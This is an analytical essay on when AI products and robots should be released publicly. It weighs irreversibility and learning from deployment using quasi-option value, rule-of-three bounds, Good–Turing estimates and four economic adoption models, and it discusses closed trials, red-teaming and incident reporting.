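One view is that companies should release products early because designers can't think of everything users will do, and it is better to discover a problem with 500 customers than with 5 million. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected serious risks from AI but that the only appropriate way to address them was to "ship product and learn". The economist Joshua Gans is more cautious, and in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) he recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

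The opposing view is that a public release changes what everyone is trying to observe. Customers invent uses, developers publish applications, competitors copy the product, and some people come to depend on it, so the uses change before the company has understood them. For example, regulators learned a good deal about careless pilots near airports from years of hobby drone sales, but very little about how drones would be used in war.

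These views conflict less than they seem to, because early use reveals some harms much better than others. It also matters whether anyone can still do something about a harm once it appears.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the value of waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what needs changing. By the time its harms are clear, industry and daily life depend on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Early release helps people learn what needs changing sooner, but it also makes them dependent on the technology sooner.

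Dependence can make a technology practically irreversible even if someone could still switch it off. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible when new products become so embedded in society that people's lives depend on them. Suppose a family buys a robot that lifts a disabled father out of bed, and after two years they have let his carer go. If the robot's maker then discovers a fault and withdraws the lifting application, the father can't get out of bed.

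In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed the value of waiting before building on wild land, when the development can't be undone. The OECD defines their "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out a simple two-period version that also applies to deploying a robot.

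Suppose a company can open its robot to outside developers this year or next year, and can't close it again because developers will have copied the tools. Opening this year brings an extra $10 million. From next year on, an open platform has an 80% chance of producing a $60 million benefit and a 20% chance of producing a $100 million loss. By next year the company will know which outcome to expect.

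- If it opens now, the expected value is 10 + 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = $38 million.
- If it waits and opens only on good news, the expected value is 0.8 × 60 = $48 million.

The company should wait. If it ignored what it would learn in the meantime, it would value waiting at only 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = $28 million and would open now. The $20 million difference between the two valuations of waiting is the quasi-option value.

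Opening now can be better than waiting, even when the step is irreversible. If the possible loss were $40 million instead of $100 million, opening now would be worth $50 million, while waiting would still be worth $48 million. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed waiting is always right.

The example also assumes what Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning, meaning that the knowledge arrives whether or not the company opens the robot. If the company can learn only by opening it (dependent learning), it learns nothing by waiting a year. With the original numbers and the same risks, waiting is then worth $28 million and opening now is worth $38 million, so the company should open the robot now.

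Fisher and Hanemann therefore ask whether development is the only way to get the information, and how much development is needed. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast, but a few exploratory wells are enough. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anybody building on the land. Engineers can learn in a test hall how a robot balances on a wet floor, but not what thousands of strangers will program it to do.

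### What a clean record can establish

Suppose people have used an application 100,000 times without a serious incident. If every use has the same chance *r* of causing one, independently of the others, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − *r*)^100,000

If the incident rate were about 3 in 100,000 uses, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in 100,000 uses. At any higher rate, there would have been at least one incident more than 95% of the time, so 3 in 100,000 is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this shortcut (three divided by the number of uses without an incident) the rule of three.

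A rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean about 300 incidents in the next ten million uses. The true number may be zero, but the record can't rule out 300. To lower the upper bound on the rate to one in ten million, the company would need 30 million uses without an incident.

The bound also gives a rule for how fast to expand, because the number of incidents it allows in the next stage depends on how large that stage is relative to the record so far. After 100,000 uses, a next stage of ten million is 100 times as large, and the bound allows about 300 incidents. It allows 30 if the next stage is ten times as large, and three if it is the same size. A company that expands in small steps and stops when something goes wrong therefore risks far fewer injuries than one that runs a successful pilot and then sells to everyone.

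When many robots can fail together, the trials to count are the events that could cause a shared failure, not individual uses. If a bad software update could disable a whole fleet, each update is a single trial, however many times the robots run between updates. After 20 updates without a fleet-wide failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of one is still about 14% per update. Even ten million safe runs over that period would provide almost no evidence about the next update.

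The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, which third-party development makes unlikely. Suppose that all 100,000 clean uses came from 20 applications, and that 40% of the next ten million will come from applications nobody has written yet. The bound allows for about 180 incidents in the six million familiar uses, but it doesn't apply to the other four million. If the new applications caused harm once in 1,000 uses, there would be 4,000 incidents, which would still be consistent with the company's past record.

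### Estimating how much is still unseen

A company can at least estimate how often it will meet a new kind of use. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German ciphers. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next use is of a kind never seen before is

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of uses observed

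If a robot company has classified 10,000 uses and found 400 kinds that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next use will be of a new kind is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. This works because if a use chosen at random from the 10,000 had come last, it would have been new to the company only if no other use was of the same kind, which is true of 400 of them. About 40 of the next 1,000 uses should be of kinds missing from the company's list.

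The share of uses that count as new depends on how finely the company sorts them. If "cleaning" is one kind, few uses will look new, but if "cleaning a glass table with a child in the room" is a kind, most will. The categories should separate uses that differ in how they could hurt someone. If the categories stay consistent, the trend is more informative than any single figure. A fall from 4% to 0.5% over a year means that use is stabilizing and the incident record is becoming a better guide. If the share jumps back to 4% after the company opens an app store, the old record has become much less useful.

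The Good–Turing estimate misses deliberate misuse because it treats the next use as another draw from the same pool, while attackers respond to what the company does. When the company blocks one method, they look for another, and they may wait until the platform is large enough to be worth attacking. They also hide their misuse among ordinary uses. A stalker who makes a robot follow someone will appear in the records under "following a person", a kind of use the company has seen many times.

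The estimate can miss a rare catastrophe because it measures how common unseen uses are, not how harmful they are. The missing 4% could consist entirely of harmless uses, such as dressing robots up for parties. It could also include a use with a probability of one in 100 million that would kill hundreds of people, and the estimate would still be 4%. A familiar application could also cause a catastrophe in unusual circumstances.

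### Four economic models of adoption

Economists disagree widely about how fast society should adopt a technology that may be harmful, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms and whether they can reverse its adoption.

#### Learning that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that could spread through every industry, and finds that adoption should be gradual, starting slowly and speeding up later. In the model, the new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove AI chatbots from teaching even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

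In this model people learn only by waiting. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, regardless of how many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if one will, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output.

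With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, the harm grows along with the technology's abilities, and when the long-run gains are very large, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison.

These results come from one example, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain its inputs are. They also say that early adoption might increase the risks or help people learn about them, but their main model includes neither effect. They propose letting industries with little potential for harm adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

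#### Learning that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In the paper's two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it, so society learns nothing without adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

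Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period but causes harm of 4 per period if the technology is harmful, and that society gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. The table shows how much society should adopt in the first period for different initial probabilities that the technology is harmful. The laboratory in the last row detects half of all harmful technologies in one period.

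| Source of knowledge | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full adoption below 25%, otherwise none | Full adoption below 25%, otherwise none |
| Use | Full adoption below 39%, otherwise none | Full adoption below 15%, partial up to about 29%, then none |
| Laboratory tests | Full adoption below 25%, otherwise none yet | Full adoption below 19%, otherwise none yet |

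(These percentages come from solving the payoffs Gans defines. Some of the formulas in his January 2024 manuscript appear to contain slips and would give different figures.)

If the chance of harm is 30% and nobody learns from use, adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period, so society should refuse. If people learn from use and can reverse adoption, the loss of 0.2 produces knowledge with an expected value of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in the second period, so society should adopt at once. If adoption can't be reversed, the knowledge comes too late to help those who have already adopted, so society should refuse.

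Partial adoption is worthwhile only when people learn from use and can't reverse adoption. With a 20% chance of harm, the best first step is about two thirds of full adoption, which is much larger than a small pilot. This result follows from assuming that doubling the number of users always doubles the chance of discovering a harm, which seems wrong for most robots. If 500 homes are enough to show that a robot falls on rugs, the next 5,000 add little information.

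#### Learning that comes from a test

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a company can try a product on a limited group and then withdraw it. A larger group is more likely to produce useful information, but each additional user raises the chance by less. For instance, if a trial with 10,000 users were certain to produce useful information, one with 2,500 might have a 50% chance and one with 100 a 10% chance.

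The regulator's best policy is then to allow a full release if uncertainty about harm to other people is low. If it is high, the regulator limits the first release to a test group and uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or make the company withdraw it. Some uncertainty remains even after a successful test, because the model allows for harms that develop only over the long run.

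Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why the regulator can't simply tax the harm. Companies in their model are more optimistic than the regulator, so they expect a smaller tax bill and release too much. The regulator can't correct for this because it doesn't know what each company believes. In a later working paper, however, Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many situations. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that the case for a mandatory test is stronger when a company could cause far more harm than it could pay for.

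Their treatment of irreversible products is less convincing. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator simply allows the product or forbids it. This assumption rules out the possibility that a small irreversible release might teach people something useful before a larger one. Fisher and Hanemann's exploratory oil wells are an example of a small irreversible step that does this.

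#### Learning from both use and time

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how people learn both as a technology spreads and as time passes. Some side effects appear only after both. A drug's effect on the heart, for example, might take many patients and several years to show. In the model, adoption can never go down.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may spread by a given date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. A company with private evidence of danger may go slower, which leaves the regulator no worse off. They prove that, for the kinds of companies they consider, no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee across everything the company might know and however much it might gain from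 success. The cap is also credible because the regulator has no reason to abandon it later.

A robot store could apply a simple version of such a cap by copying Google's 50-device limit for hobbyist developers and raising it as an application builds up a safe record.

#### What drives the different answers

| Model | Can people go back? | Where knowledge comes from | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
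| Acemoglu and Lensman | Not always | Time | Adopt slowly, over decades in their example |
| Gans | Both cases | Use, compared with laboratory tests | Adopt early if people learn from use and can go back |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Yes, in the main model | A test on a limited group | Test when uncertainty is high, then approve or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No | Use and time | Cap the speed and adjust it |

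Reversibility matters a great deal, but whether a society should adopt a technology early depends more on where its knowledge about the technology comes from. In Gans's model, even a society that can reverse adoption gains nothing by adopting early to learn if it could learn just as much in a laboratory.

The main versions of all four models assume that a technology's harmfulness is fixed but initially unknown. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a technology that becomes safer while people develop protections. None of the main versions allows a safe technology to become dangerous because outsiders built something new on it, which is the main worry about open platforms. An open platform could pass Guerreiro and colleagues' test and become harmful months later, when someone publishes an application that didn't exist during the test. The approval would have to expire or cover only the applications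 already tested.

### Conditions for learning from deployment

A simple calculation shows when a public trial is worth its risks. Suppose a company will release an application to everyone next year unless it finds a reason not to, and is considering a limited public trial first. The application is harmful with probability *p*. If it is, a full release will cause a loss *L*, and the trial itself will cause a smaller loss *h*. The trial prevents the larger loss only if

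- people notice the harm and connect it with the application (probability *v*),
- they do so before the full release (probability *q*),
- somebody with the power to stop the application does so (probability *a*), and
- stopping it still prevents most of the loss (a fraction *r*).

The expected gain from the trial is then

*p* × (*v* × *q* × *a* × *r* × *L* − *h*)

This ignores the ordinary benefits of using the application, but it shows why deployment has to meet all the conditions. The harm must be visible, quick and reversible, someone must be able to act, and the damage from the trial must be bounded. Because the factors multiply, one very low factor makes the trial nearly worthless even if the others are high.

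Suppose there is a 10% chance that the application is harmful, in which case a full release would cause $100 million in losses and the trial would cause $1 million. If *v* is 80% and the other factors are 90%, the trial is worth about $5.7 million. If the harm takes years to appear, so that *q* is only 10%, the trial is worth only about $550,000. If instead copies of the application spread during the trial, so that stopping it prevents only 1% of the loss, the trial does more harm than good.

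Judged by the conditions, early public deployment of a platform can reduce uncertainty about one harm and increase it about another. The table shows how the conditions apply to Unitree's G1 humanoid and OpenAI's API.

| Condition | G1: falls during a downloaded dance | G1: owner secretly spies on a partner | API: spam | API: help with planning a serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes, the robot can record a fall | Rarely | Often, from the volume of similar messages | Hardly, since legitimate researchers ask similar questions |
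| Quick | Seconds | Months, or never | Days | Perhaps months after the last request |
| Bounded | Usually one room per fall | One household per owner | Yes, if accounts have sending limits | No |
| Reversible | Withdrawing the dance prevents further falls | The recordings remain | Closing the account stops new text | The attacker keeps the answers |
| Someone can act | Unitree, if it can disable installed copies | Police or a court, once the victim knows | OpenAI | OpenAI, but probably too late |

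Unitree would therefore learn a lot about dances on slippery floors from a trial of 50 robots, but almost nothing about spying. OpenAI learned from public use that people were using its model to send spam for dubious medical products, but this does not show that public use would also warn it of a serious attack in time. If OpenAI had published the model for download instead, even spam would have failed two of the conditions, because OpenAI could not have seen the messages or stopped them.

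Who runs the trial also matters. The developer of a faulty application may be the first to hear complaints and have the most to lose by passing them on. If the platform owner sees complaints directly and can stop the application without the developer, *a* no longer depends on the developer's honesty. When ClawHub opened with hardly any checks, harm appeared quickly and was fairly visible, but volunteers had to find and remove each malicious skill by hand.

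The conditions can also weaken during a trial. A robot becomes harder to withdraw as people come to rely on it, so *r* falls. A platform owner could slow this by telling users when the trial will end and making sure they keep another way of doing the job. For instance, the family with the lifting robot would keep its carer for the first six months. Keeping this alternative makes the trial more expensive, but without it the company might find a fault and feel unable to act on it.

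### Learning without a public release

#### Laboratory tests and closed trials

Gans argues that laboratory results carry over to the real world when the thing being tested behaves the same way in both. He lists drugs, building codes and physical product safety as areas where testing before sale is common. Laboratory results carry over badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A laboratory can measure how hard a robot's arm hits a dummy, but not whether parents will leave a child alone with the robot after six months without an accident.

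Closed trials come between laboratory testing and public release. The company chooses the participants, watches them closely and can end the trial at any time. Britain's financial regulator introduced such trials for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted them since, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. They also cite schemes for self-driving vehicles in the United States and Germany, and Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

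For a home robot, a company could pay 200 varied households to use it for 50 days each, with engineers able to stop any robot remotely. If nobody suffered a serious injury in those 10,000 days of use, the upper bound on the rate of serious injury would be 3 in 10,000 per day, assuming the days were independent. The true bound would be somewhat higher because days in the same household are not entirely independent. Its stairs, for example, are the same every day. The trial would find common accidents cheaply, but it would probably miss most deliberate misuse, because people tend not to misuse a robot when they know engineers are watching.

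#### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is a better way to study deliberate misuse, because the company can pay experts to try to turn a robot against its owner in an empty building, where success hurts nobody. The history of OpenAI's models shows that red teams are good at finding out what is possible but poor at predicting what people will actually try.

A company can estimate how many flaws its red teams have missed by hiring two that work separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all the flaws, which makes about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 of these between them, leaving about five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If the lists had only two flaws in common, the estimated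 total would be 150, of which the teams would have found 33.

#### Incident reporting

Once a product is on sale, incident reporting provides more information from the same number of users. In the calculation above, it raises the chance of noticing a harm. It also lets platform owners learn from each other. If one company's robot tips over when an application makes it reach sideways, a competitor can test its own robot before anyone is hurt.

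Estimating an incident rate from reports requires knowing the number of uses and the share of incidents that people report. If only one serious incident in ten reaches the database, then 100,000 uses without a report give an upper bound of 30 incidents per 100,000 uses, not 3. At that rate, there could be as many as 3,000 incidents in the next ten million uses. A regulator could estimate the share reported by comparing the database with hospital records in a few cities.
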